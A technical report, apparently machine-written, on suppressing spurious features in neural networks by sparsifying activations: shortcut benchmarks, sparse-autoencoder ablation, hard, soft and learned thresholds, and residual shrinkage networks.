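# Sparsifying Neural Network Activations to Suppress Unwanted Features

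## What unwanted features are and what sparsifying activations means

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an image or a text into a prediction. Some activations carry unwanted features, which are information the developer doesn't want the prediction to depend on, such as the scenery behind a bird in a photograph or the gender of the person in a biography. Sparsifying activations means setting some of them to exactly zero. To suppress an unwanted feature, developers zero the activations that carry it, or shrink them towards zero, so that the prediction has to depend on other information. They can do this in a trained network, or they can zero parts of the gradients that the network learns from during training.

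### Activations, gradients and features

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the notation of the survey by Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, the first layer computes

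$$x_1 = \max(0,\; W_1 x_0 + b_1),$$

where $x_0$ is the input, $W_1$ holds the weights and $b_1$ the constants. Each entry of $x_1$ is the activation of one unit, or neuron, for that input. The next layer takes $x_1$ as its own input, and so on up to the last layer, which produces the prediction.

Training begins with random or previously trained weights. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. A backward pass through the layers then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The training procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. It does not distinguish correct answers reached for good reasons from those reached for bad ones.

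A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. It usually corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and projecting the activations onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A feature need not correspond to a single unit, so Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, distinguishes features from components. Units are part of the architecture, while features are hypotheses about the variables the network computes with. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Zhao's example is a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

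The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has units by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $w_i$ (of length one), projecting the activations onto $w_i$ gives

$$x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle\, x_j .$$

The sum is interference from other features. It stays small as long as few features are present at once and their directions do not overlap much.

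Suppose a toy layer of two units stores "long beak" along the direction (1, 0), "water in the background" along (0.6, 0.8) and "webbed feet" along (0, 1). The second unit outputs 0.8 for water and 1 for webbed feet. If a developer sets that unit to zero to remove the water, the reading for water falls from 1 to 0.36, and the reading for webbed feet falls from 1 to 0. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, expect that switching off a network's own neurons would cause a catastrophic loss of performance, because the same neurons encode features the task needs and features it does not.

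### How training produces unwanted features

An unwanted feature is one that the developer does not want the model to use, whether or not it helps prediction. Many unwanted features are spurious features, also called shortcuts, meaning they predict the label in the training data but not reliably when the model is in use.

The standard demonstration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

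Average accuracy doesn't show how the model does on those exceptions. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The shares in the table below follow from how the training set was constructed, but the accuracies are invented for illustration.

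| Group | Share of training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 80% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 96% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 60% |
| **Average, weighted by share** | | **97.2%** |
| **Average, groups weighted equally** | | **83.8%** |
| **Worst group** | | **60%** |

Papers differ in which average they report, and the gap between the two averages can be larger than the effect of a method. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the data. With ordinary training, their ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier) reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but the background still misled it on new pictures. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group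 accuracy was 6.7%.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labeled "waterbird" in the Waterbirds dataset are landbirds, and that this error distorts worst-group accuracy. Small differences between methods on the original labels are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) provides a less artificial example, from text. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and inferred a binary gender label from the pronouns. They trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence, then measured how much more often the classifiers recognised women than men in each occupation. This gap rose with the share of women in the occupation, with a correlation of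 0.85 for a classifier that used only which words occurred. When they deleted first names and words such as "she" and "mr" and trained again, the gaps shrank, but the correlation only fell to 0.74 because other words served as proxies for gender. Such proxies are one reason to look for the feature inside the network instead of only deleting words from the input.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) turned the same biographies into a harder test. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly. The balanced test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, gave answers on the balanced set that matched the person's gender in 87.4% of cases and the profession in 61.9%. Worst-group accuracy was 24.4%, well below the 50% that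 guessing would give.

The medical example comes from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), where the task is to separate malignant from benign skin lesions. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) worked with 21,654 images and found colourful patches, which have no medical meaning for the diagnosis, in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Several papers describe the patches as bandages, but Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) identify them as colour calibration charts in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces them to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed the patches next to healthy lesions.

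Nauta and colleagues measured how much a standard classifier depended on the patches. When they painted over the patches in benign images, the classifier's prediction changed from benign to malignant for 21.1% of those images. When they pasted patches into malignant images, its prediction changed to benign for 69.5% of the lesions it had previously caught. Shortcut learning explains only part of this second effect. A classifier they had trained on images without patches still changed its prediction in 33.5% of such cases, perhaps because a pasted patch was unlike anything in its training data.

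The same difficulty affects worst-group accuracy on ISIC, because the archive has almost no malignant lesions with a patch, the group that matters most. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers traditionally use three groups instead of four. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) creates the missing group by adding patches to 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. Ahsan and colleagues report that 0.5% of malignant images have a bandage, rather than zero, so the versions of the dataset differ.

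The patches are still used as a test case, most recently in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), and both image benchmarks remain difficult for uncorrected models. Ahsan and colleagues report that an uncorrected ResNet-50 scores 33.5% on the worst ISIC group, compared with an average of 71.6% over groups, and 67.9% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with an average of 82.7%.

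### Sparsity and the reasons for it

The sparsity of a list of activations is the share of its entries that are exactly zero. Papers also often use L0, the number of non-zero entries, and L1, the sum of the entries' absolute values. The list (3, 0, −0.5, 0, 0, 1) has a sparsity of 50%, an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 4.5. Halving every entry halves L1 but doesn't change L0 or the sparsity. Penalising L1 therefore encourages smaller activations as well as fewer non-zero ones. The same measures apply to gradients and weights.

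Most research on sparsity aims to make computation more efficient. Multiplications by zero can be skipped, and with suitable storage, zeros take up hardly any memory. Hoefler and colleagues found in 2021 that methods at the time could shrink models by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy. For this purpose, it doesn't matter which values become zero as long as the output stays the same.

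Sparsity can also make a network easier to interpret, and Zhao gives a geometric argument for why. If many directions are active on every input, rotating them together gives an equally good description of the activations, so a single direction need not have a stable meaning. If only a few are active at a time, most rotations would destroy the sparsity, which distinguishes one set of directions from the others. This argument applies to sparse descriptions of activations. Hoefler and colleagues left open whether removing weights makes a large network easier to understand.

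Suppressing unwanted features requires setting specific activations to zero, so this report distinguishes untargeted from targeted sparsification. Untargeted sparsification sets activations to zero if their size falls below a cut-off, regardless of what they represent. Targeted sparsification removes activations that someone has chosen because of what they represent, whether they are large or small.

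Suppose a network represents a photograph with the activations 4.0 for a water background, 1.5 for the shape of the beak and 0.3 for the plumage. A cut-off at 2 sets the beak and plumage activations to zero, so the classifier can use only the background. A targeted rule sets only the background activation to zero. The cut-off produces sparser activations but a worse classifier, so high sparsity is not evidence that the unwanted feature has been removed.

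Real shortcuts can be similarly strong. Gender outweighed profession in Marks and colleagues' classifier, and a coloured patch was often enough to overturn a cancer diagnosis. Both results measure influence on the decision rather than the size of an activation, and a small activation can have a large effect through a large weight. A magnitude cut-off will remove unwanted features that happen to be weak, so it might remove a shortcut by luck, but it isn't guaranteed to. Raising the cut-off until the shortcut disappears may remove useful features first.

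Marks and colleagues point out that a signal can be unwanted simply because the model was not meant to use it, even if it predicts the label well. In their training set, gender and profession predict the label equally well, so no statistic that relates features to labels in that data could show which one to remove. That information has to come from outside the training set, either from a person who inspects the features or from extra examples labeled for the unwanted property.

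### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

Targeted sparsification also needs a unit that represents the unwanted feature and little else. Polysemantic neurons rarely meet this requirement, so many current methods first translate a layer's activations into a longer list of more specific units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained separately on those activations. In the common form that Zhao describes, an encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(a - b_e) + c_e)$ from the activations $a$, and a decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{a} = W_d z + b_d$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction in the original space. There are many more latents than original units (64 times as many in the work of Marks and colleagues), but training penalises the L1 norm of $z$ along with the mismatch between $a$ and $\hat{a}$,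 so only a few latents are active for any one input. The difference $a - \hat{a}$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the latents fail to capture. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, this error was 1% to 15% of the variance. Editing the latents cannot remove any part of an unwanted feature that lies in the error.

Once a developer has found the unit or latent that carries an unwanted feature, the simplest way to suppress it is ablation, which replaces its activation with a constant so that it carries no information about the input. Zero-ablation sets the activation to zero. For a latent with activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, this subtracts $z_j d_j$ from the layer's activations and leaves the other latents unchanged. Mean-ablation uses the average activation over a dataset. If a latent represents water backgrounds, zero-ablation makes the later layers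 process every photograph as if it showed no water, while mean-ablation makes them process every photograph as if it showed the average amount.

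## Hard and soft thresholds: formulas and a worked example

Ablation removes an activation that a developer has picked out. A threshold function removes activations automatically, by comparing the size of each one with a cut-off. The two standard versions both output zero for small activations and differ in how they treat the rest. For an activation $x$ and a cut-off $\tau > 0$, the hard threshold is

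$$H_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } |x| > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the soft threshold is

$$S_\tau(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - \tau,\; 0).$$

The hard threshold leaves the surviving activations unchanged, while the soft threshold moves each of them towards zero by $\tau$. Statisticians developed much of the theory of thresholding to remove noise from signals, and neural networks use the same functions, or similar ones, as activation functions. Developers can also apply them to gradients.

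### Deriving the two rules

Each rule is the exact solution to a small optimisation problem: find a number $z$ that stays close to the original activation $x$ but also has a low penalty for being non-zero. Suppose first that the penalty grows in proportion to the size of $z$, so that we minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x - z)^2 + \lambda |z| .$$

*A survey of sparse representation* (2016) solves this case by case. If $z$ is positive, the derivative with respect to $z$ is $z - x + \lambda$, which equals zero at $z = x - \lambda$. That value is positive only if $x > \lambda$. If $z$ is negative, the same steps give $z = x + \lambda$, which requires $x < -\lambda$. When $x$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, neither case has a solution, so the minimum is at $z = 0$. Together, these cases define the soft threshold with cut-off $\lambda$.

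The derivation also shows why large activations shrink as much as small ones. With $x = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, leaving $z$ at 4 gives a penalty of 4 and no mismatch. Lowering $z$ to 3 gives a penalty of 3 and a mismatch of 0.5, for a total of 3.5. Lowering it to 2 raises the total to 4. For any $x$ above $\lambda$, each unit of reduction in $z$ lowers the penalty by the same amount, so the total is lowest when the gap between $x$ and $z$ is $\lambda$.

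Now replace $\lambda|z|$ with a fixed charge of $\lambda$ for any non-zero $z$. The size of $z$ no longer affects the penalty, so the best non-zero choice is $z = x$, which costs $\lambda$. Choosing $z = 0$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$. Keeping the activation is cheaper when $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 > \lambda$, or

$$|x| > \sqrt{2\lambda},$$

which gives the hard threshold with cut-off $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. Exactly at the cut-off the two choices cost the same, and *ℓ0 Factor Analysis* (2024) settles the tie in favour of zero, as the formula above does.

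A proximal operator is a function that solves a problem of this form. For a list of activations, the size penalties add up to $\lambda$ times the L1 norm, and the fixed penalties for nonzero activations add up to $\lambda$ times L0. Each activation's problem can still be solved separately, so *A Unified Framework for Sparse Relaxed Regularized Regression* (2018) obtains an entrywise soft threshold from L1 and an entrywise hard threshold from L0.

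The soft and hard rules usually have different cut-offs at the same $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the soft rule cuts at 0.5 and the hard rule at 1. The cut-offs coincide only at $\lambda = 2$. Comparing L1 and L0 penalties at equal $\lambda$ therefore usually means comparing them at different levels of sparsity.

### The rules applied to four activations

Suppose a layer outputs the activations (4.0, 1.5, 0.9, −0.4) and the cut-off is 1.

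| | Activations | L0 | L1 | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4.0, 1.5, 0.9, −0.4) | 4 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Hard threshold | (4.0, 1.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Soft threshold | (3.0, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |

Both rules zero the same two activations, so they produce the same sparsity. The soft rule also changes the relative sizes of the two remaining activations, because subtracting 1 removes a quarter of the first and two thirds of the second.

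Suppose that the first activation is a shortcut, such as a water background, and the third is the feature that the developer wants the model to use. Both rules keep the shortcut and delete the wanted feature. Suppose also that a classifier computes its "waterbird" score by subtracting the second and third activations, which are signs of a landbird, from the first. For a landbird photographed on water, the original score is 4.0 − 1.5 − 0.9 = 1.6, so the classifier wrongly predicts "waterbird". Either threshold raises the score to 2.5, which makes the error larger. Ablating only the shortcut lowers the score to −2.4, and the classifier correctly predicts "landbird".

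A higher cut-off would remove the second activation before it reached the shortcut. Choosing between a hard and a soft threshold is therefore separate from choosing what to suppress, but it affects how accurately the remaining features are preserved.

### Bias, continuity and stability

The soft threshold understates every surviving activation by $\tau$. Statisticians call this bias, and researchers who work on sparse autoencoders call it shrinkage. *Adaptive scaling for soft-thresholding estimator* (2016) traces it to the use of one parameter to set both the cut-off and the amount of shrinkage, so raising $\tau$ to remove more noise also shrinks the remaining activations more. Multiplying the output by a constant can't undo this. In the example, multiplying the soft output by 4/3 restores the first activation to 4.0 but raises the second only to 0.67, when its original value was 1.5.

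*A Novel Regularization Based on the Error Function for Sparse Recovery* (2020) describes a graphical test for this bias, which is to plot the output against the input and see whether the curve approaches the diagonal as inputs grow. Above the cut-off, the hard threshold's curve lies on the diagonal, while the soft threshold's curve runs parallel to it. The hard threshold still makes errors, since it sets real signals below the cut-off to zero.

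The hard threshold's main weakness is its jump at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1, an activation of 0.99 becomes 0 while one of 1.01 stays at 1.01, so a change of 0.02 in the input produces a change of 1.01 in the output. The soft threshold turns the same two activations into 0 and 0.01. In signal processing, the hard threshold's jump can cause spurious oscillations in the reconstructed signal (*Wavelet methods in statistics*, 2007).

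More generally, the soft threshold never moves two activations further apart, because its graph has a slope of either 0 or 1. The same holds for whole lists of activations. This applies only to a single thresholding step, and the weights between the layers of a deep network can still enlarge a difference.

Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, put numbers on the difference. They consider $n$ data points with $d$ coordinates each, all between $-r$ and $r$. They average the points, apply a threshold to each coordinate of the average, and ask how far the result can move if someone replaces one data point. The replacement moves each coordinate of the average by at most $2r/n$. The soft-thresholded result therefore moves by at most

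$$\frac{2r\sqrt{d}}{n},$$

and some datasets reach this limit. For the hard threshold, the limit is

$$\left(\tau + \frac{2r}{n}\right)\sqrt{d},$$

because a coordinate just below the cut-off can jump by about $\tau$. With 1,000 data points, 100 coordinates, $r = 1$ and a cut-off of 0.1, the limits are 0.02 for the soft rule and 1.02 for the hard rule. More data makes the soft limit shrink towards zero, while the hard limit can't fall below $\tau\sqrt{d}$ unless the cut-off falls too.

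These are worst cases. For activations well away from the cut-off, the hard rule is just as steady as the soft one. The soft rule's advantage is also limited to the activations' values. With the same cut-off, both rules leave the same activations non-zero. If the cut-off is 1, an activation that moves from 0.99 to 1.01 becomes non-zero under either rule. Someone who interprets a network by which units are active would therefore see the same changes under both rules.

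Firm thresholding, also called semi-soft thresholding, is a compromise with two cut-offs, $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$. Vimalajeewa, Lakmini and Vidakovic (2026), in *Machine Learning Integrated in Wavelet Shrinkage (MLShrink)*, describe it as a rule that zeroes values up to $\lambda_1$, keeps values from $\lambda_2$ upwards unchanged, and maps a value $x$ in between to

$$\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\frac{\lambda_2(|x| - \lambda_1)}{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}.$$

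With cut-offs at 1 and 2, the four activations become (4.0, 1.0, 0, 0). The strong activation keeps its full value and the function has no jump. However, the function is steeper between the cut-offs, with a slope of 2, so it can double a small change there. Moving the cut-offs closer together increases this slope until the rule becomes a hard threshold.

Vimalajeewa and colleagues object that firm thresholding still decides by size alone, although size is weak evidence for whether to keep values in the middle band. Their method zeroes values below the lower cut-off, keeps values above the upper one, and trains a classifier to decide on those in between. The classifier also uses each value's position in the signal's hierarchy of scales and the size of its neighbours. They prove that the method's extra error, relative to an ideal choice within the band, comes entirely from misclassified values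 there. Suppressing a shortcut also requires evidence other than size, but this method keeps everything above the upper cut-off, so it would keep a strong shortcut.

### Estimation error

To compare how close the two rules come to the true values, suppose each of $m$ observed values is a true value $\theta_i$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Keeping an observation gives an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, and replacing it with zero gives $\theta_i^2$. An ideal rule based on the true values would therefore keep an observation only if $\theta_i^2 > \sigma^2$. Nobody knows the true values in practice, but the error of this ideal rule provides a benchmark.

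Donoho and Johnstone (1994) proposed a soft threshold with the cut-off

$$\tau = \sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}.$$

They proved that its error stays within a logarithmic factor of the benchmark whatever the true values are, as *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) recounts. *Wavelet methods in statistics* credits them with a similar guarantee for the hard threshold. The cut-off grows slowly with the number of values. For $\sigma = 1$, it is 3.7 with 1,000 values and 4.3 with 10,000.

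Two rules can both satisfy a guarantee that holds within a logarithmic factor and still have very different errors. When the true value is far above the cut-off of 3.7, the hard rule almost always keeps the observation unchanged, so its expected squared error is about 1, the variance of the noise. The soft rule also subtracts 3.7, which raises the expected squared error to $1 + 3.7^2$, or about 15. At this cut-off, the hard rule is therefore much more accurate for strong signals, while both rules have errors close to zero when the true value is zero.

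Chakraborty and colleagues note that both rules can reach a nearly optimal error rate when estimating an average with only a few non-zero coordinates. They then propose an estimator that is more stable than either. It keeps the $s$ largest coordinates in absolute value and moves each towards zero by the size of the next largest one. With $s = 2$, the four activations in the example become (3.1, 0.6, 0, 0). Replacing one data point moves the result by at most $4\sqrt{2}\,r\sqrt{s}/n$, which depends on the number of coordinates kept rather than the total number. With four coordinates kept out of the 100 in the earlier calculation, this limit is 0.011. The added stability does not worsen the error rate. This matters because, as they point out, an estimator that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless.

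Results on real data are mixed. Sahtout, Wang and Ghimire (2025), in *Different thresholding methods on Nearest Shrunken Centroid algorithm*, compared thresholds in a classifier that identifies cancer types from the activity of thousands of genes. The original classifier uses a soft threshold and kept 2,611 genes on average across ten datasets. They tried two replacements, a hard threshold and a rank-based one that keeps a fixed number of the largest values. On a dataset of childhood tumours, all three versions misclassified one of 20 test samples in nearly every run, but the rank-based version needed a third as many genes as the soft one. On breast cancer data, the rank-based version had the lowest error and the hard version the highest average error. On a dataset with many kinds of cancer, the soft version was the most accurate and kept the fewest genes.

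Sahtout and colleagues say the soft rule usually keeps a large number of genes because of its bias. This probably happens because a high cut-off also weakens the useful genes, so tuning for accuracy favours a low cut-off, which keeps more genes. Overall, they report better accuracy and smaller models with the alternatives, but there are exceptions, so a hard threshold won't necessarily do better on a new problem.

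Estimation theory also does not distinguish unwanted features from useful ones. It treats every true value as signal, including the strength of a water background, so a threshold with low estimation error accurately reproduces this shortcut along with everything else.

### ReLU, JumpReLU, top-k and gates

Many common activation functions are versions of these two rules that never output negative numbers. A shifted ReLU, $\max(x - \alpha, 0)$, is the positive half of a soft threshold with cut-off $\alpha$, as Dardikman-Yoffe and Eldar (2020) point out in *Learned SPARCOM*, a paper on microscope images. The ordinary ReLU is the same function with a cut-off of zero. A layer adds a constant to each number before applying the ReLU, so any unit with a negative constant already applies a soft threshold to the weighted sum of its inputs.

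This gives the constant two purposes, which conflict when a unit is meant to detect a feature. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an example in which the number entering the unit varies around 0 when the feature is absent and is clearly positive when it is present. With a cut-off of 0, the unit is active on half of the inputs without the feature. A cut-off of 1 excludes most of those inputs, but the unit then understates the feature's strength because it measures from 1 instead of 0.

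JumpReLU removes the conflict. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use it in sparse autoencoders, with a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the positive half of a hard threshold.

Top-k, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it, keeps the $k$ largest numbers, applies a ReLU to them and sets the others to zero. In effect, it is a hard threshold whose cut-off changes with each input so that at most $k$ activations are nonzero. Whether an activation is kept therefore depends on the others. With $k = 2$, the 1.5 in the example is kept, but it would become zero if the 0.9 rose to 1.6. BatchTopK instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs,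 so one input can have more active latents than another (*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, 2026).

*AbsTopK* (2025) shows that shifted ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k are all proximal operators, each for a different penalty on non-zero activations. A sparse autoencoder's encoder therefore amounts to one step of a standard algorithm for finding sparse descriptions. Choosing an activation function also means choosing a penalty, even for top-k autoencoders, which developers train without a sparsity penalty in the loss.

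A gated activation computes separately whether a unit is on and how strong it is. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives a simple form with a cut-off $t$ and a separate origin $d \leq t$. Ignoring a scale factor, the output is $x - d$ if $x > t$ and zero otherwise. For positive activations, setting $d = 0$ gives the hard threshold, and setting $d = t$ gives the soft one. Values of $d$ in between shrink the activation partially.

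| Rule | Setting | Output for (4.0, 1.5, 0.9, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | (4.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0) |
| Shifted ReLU | shift 1 | (3.0, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | threshold 1 | (4.0, 1.5, 0, 0) |
| Top-k | $k = 2$ | (4.0, 1.5, 0, 0) |
| Top-k | $k = 3$ | (4.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0) |
| Gated, simple form | cut-off 1, origin 0.5 | (3.5, 1.0, 0, 0) |

Every rule in the table keeps the shortcut of using an activation's strength to decide whether it stays on. More general gated units can behave differently because they compute that decision with separate weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a gated autoencoder is equivalent to one with JumpReLU only if the decision and the strength are computed with shared weights. With separate weights, a gate can switch off a strong activation and leave a weak one on if training or a developer's intervention causes it to.

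### Learning the cut-off

A developer can set a threshold by hand, but a sparse autoencoder may have over 100,000 latents, each with its own threshold, so learning them is more practical. Gradient-based training can't learn a hard threshold directly. If an activation is 1.5 and the threshold is 1, raising the threshold to 1.1 or 1.2 leaves the output at 1.5, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero. The output changes only when the threshold reaches 1.5, where it jumps to zero. Adding an L0 penalty, which counts non-zero activations, doesn't help because that count is also constant between jumps.

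The soft threshold does let ordinary training adjust the cut-off, because its output for a positive activation above the cut-off is $x - \tau$, which falls by 0.1 whenever $\tau$ rises by 0.1. But both rules block the gradient to activations below the cut-off, so a unit that is off for every input gets no gradient that could make it useful.

*A Unified Framework for Soft Threshold Pruning* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compares two responses to this blockage in methods that soft-threshold a network's weights. STR leaves the zero gradients in place and trains the cut-off along with the weights. STDS raises the cut-off on a fixed schedule and treats the threshold as the identity function when computing gradients, so the hidden value behind a zeroed weight keeps moving and can cross the cut-off again. The paper also shows that raising a soft cut-off during training acts on the surviving weights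 like an L1 penalty whose strength, $\lambda$, is the increase per step divided by the learning rate. For example, an increase of 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.1 gives $\lambda = 0.01$.

Treating a step as the identity is an example of a straight-through estimator. According to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), Geoffrey Hinton proposed the idea in a 2012 lecture. The forward pass uses the real step function, and the backward pass substitutes a nonzero gradient. The substitute is biased, and although it has the right sign for a single layer, its sign can be wrong with several layers.

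Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a more careful substitute for JumpReLU. They pretend that the derivative of the output with respect to the threshold is

$$-\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{x - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $K$ is 1 if its argument lies between −½ and ½ and 0 otherwise. Only activations within a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold contribute. With a threshold of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the window runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Of the four activations in the example, only the 0.9 lies inside it, and it contributes −2.5.

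This works because training follows the average loss over many inputs, which changes smoothly with the threshold even though the loss on any single input does not. When the threshold rises slightly, a few inputs lose the latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the exact gradient of the average loss for latent $i$:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid x_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i).$$

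Here $x_i$ is the value compared with the latent's threshold, $I_i$ measures how much the reconstruction error increases when the latent is set to zero, $\lambda$ is the penalty this removes, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of inputs at the threshold. Training raises the threshold when the penalty removed exceeds the added error and lowers it when the penalty is smaller. If a single latent could reconstruct its input perfectly, the two would balance at $\theta^2 = \lambda$. This is the hard threshold derived earlier, without the factor of 2 because the loss here omits the ½.

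The window lets us estimate this gradient from a limited batch of inputs. The estimate is noisy if $\varepsilon$ is so small that few activations fall inside the window, and distorted if $\varepsilon$ is so large that the window includes activations far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ worked well across models and layers after they scaled the data to a mean square of 1. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses the same formulas to train autoencoders on medical text.

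Another remedy is to replace the step with a smooth gate during training. For a hard threshold at 1, the output could be $x$ multiplied by $1/(1 + e^{-10(x-1)})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the cut-off. The four activations become 4.0, 1.49, 0.24 and practically zero. The cut-off now has an ordinary gradient, but none of the outputs is exactly zero, so the developer has to make the gate steeper or switch to the real threshold later. Chen and colleagues describe a smooth version of the soft threshold,

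$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\log\!\big(1 + e^{\alpha(x - \tau)}\big) - \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\alpha(x + \tau)}\big)\Big],$$

which the STDS researchers used to analyse whether their training converges. With $\alpha = 10$ and a cut-off of 1, an activation of 0.9 produces an output of 0.03 and a slope of 0.27, where the exact rule gives zero for both.

Top-k avoids the problem because the developer chooses $k$ and there is no threshold to learn. This also makes its sparsity more predictable. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the activation function's inputs. At the two highest noise levels, JumpReLU autoencoders with a target of 256 active latents had only 122 and 203, because the noise pushed activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. With top-k, the number stayed fixed because $k$ is set in advance. Developers can also combine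 the approaches. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trains autoencoders with BatchTopK and then converts them to JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents, so that an input's activations no longer depend on the rest of its batch.

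## Training networks with thresholds built into their layers

A developer can build a threshold into a network's layers before training and let training determine which activations fall below it. This sparsification is untargeted because the network learns only from the labels and, in some designs, from a penalty on active units.

### The deep residual shrinkage network

The deep residual shrinkage network applies a soft threshold that it computes separately for each input. Minghang Zhao and four colleagues introduced it in 2020 to diagnose machine faults from vibrations. Zhao (2025) estimates in *Deep Residual Shrinkage Network* that more than 1,000 publications have used the network.

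The design modifies a residual network, a type of convolutional network that includes ResNet-50. A convolutional layer slides small filters along a signal or across an image, and each filter's outputs across all positions form a channel. A residual network groups its layers into blocks and adds each block's input to its output through a skip connection. The shrinkage network applies its threshold to each block's output just before this addition.

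To find the cut-off for channel $c$, the block takes the absolute value of every activation in the channel and averages them over all positions, which gives $A_c$. It passes the averages of all channels through a small two-layer network. This ends in a sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, so it produces a factor $\alpha_c$ between 0 and 1 for each channel. The cut-off is

$$\tau_c = \alpha_c A_c ,$$

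and the block applies a soft threshold with this cut-off to every activation in the channel. Training adjusts the small network together with the rest of the weights.

Suppose a channel has the activations (3.0, −0.2, 0.4, −1.4, 0) at five positions. Their average absolute value is 1.0. If the small network outputs a factor of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 and the channel becomes (2.4, 0, 0, −0.8, 0). If different averages in the other channels led the network to output 0.3, the channel would become (2.7, 0, 0.1, −1.1, 0). A ReLU would set the −1.4 to zero.

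Because the factor is below 1, the cut-off is always below the channel's average, so the largest activation is never zeroed. This stops the network from zeroing everything, but it also means the threshold can't switch off a whole channel. If a channel responded to water with 2.0 at every position, a factor of 0.95 would leave 0.1 everywhere, and later weights could amplify it. The skip connection also limits suppression because it carries the block's input around the threshold, so a feature that an earlier block computed still reaches the next block.

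The 2020 work also describes a version with one cut-off for all channels, based on their joint average. Suppose a second channel has the activations (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3). The joint average is 0.6, and multiplying it by a factor of 0.6 gives a cut-off of 0.36, which zeroes every activation in the second channel. This version can therefore remove a whole channel, but only one that is weak compared with the others.

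The researchers tested both versions on a gearbox rig in eight conditions, one healthy and seven with a faulty bearing or gear. They recorded 3,600 signals per condition, each 0.16 seconds long, and added three types of artificial noise at several levels. The noise ranged from about a third of the signal's power to about three times the signal's power. The table gives average test accuracy.

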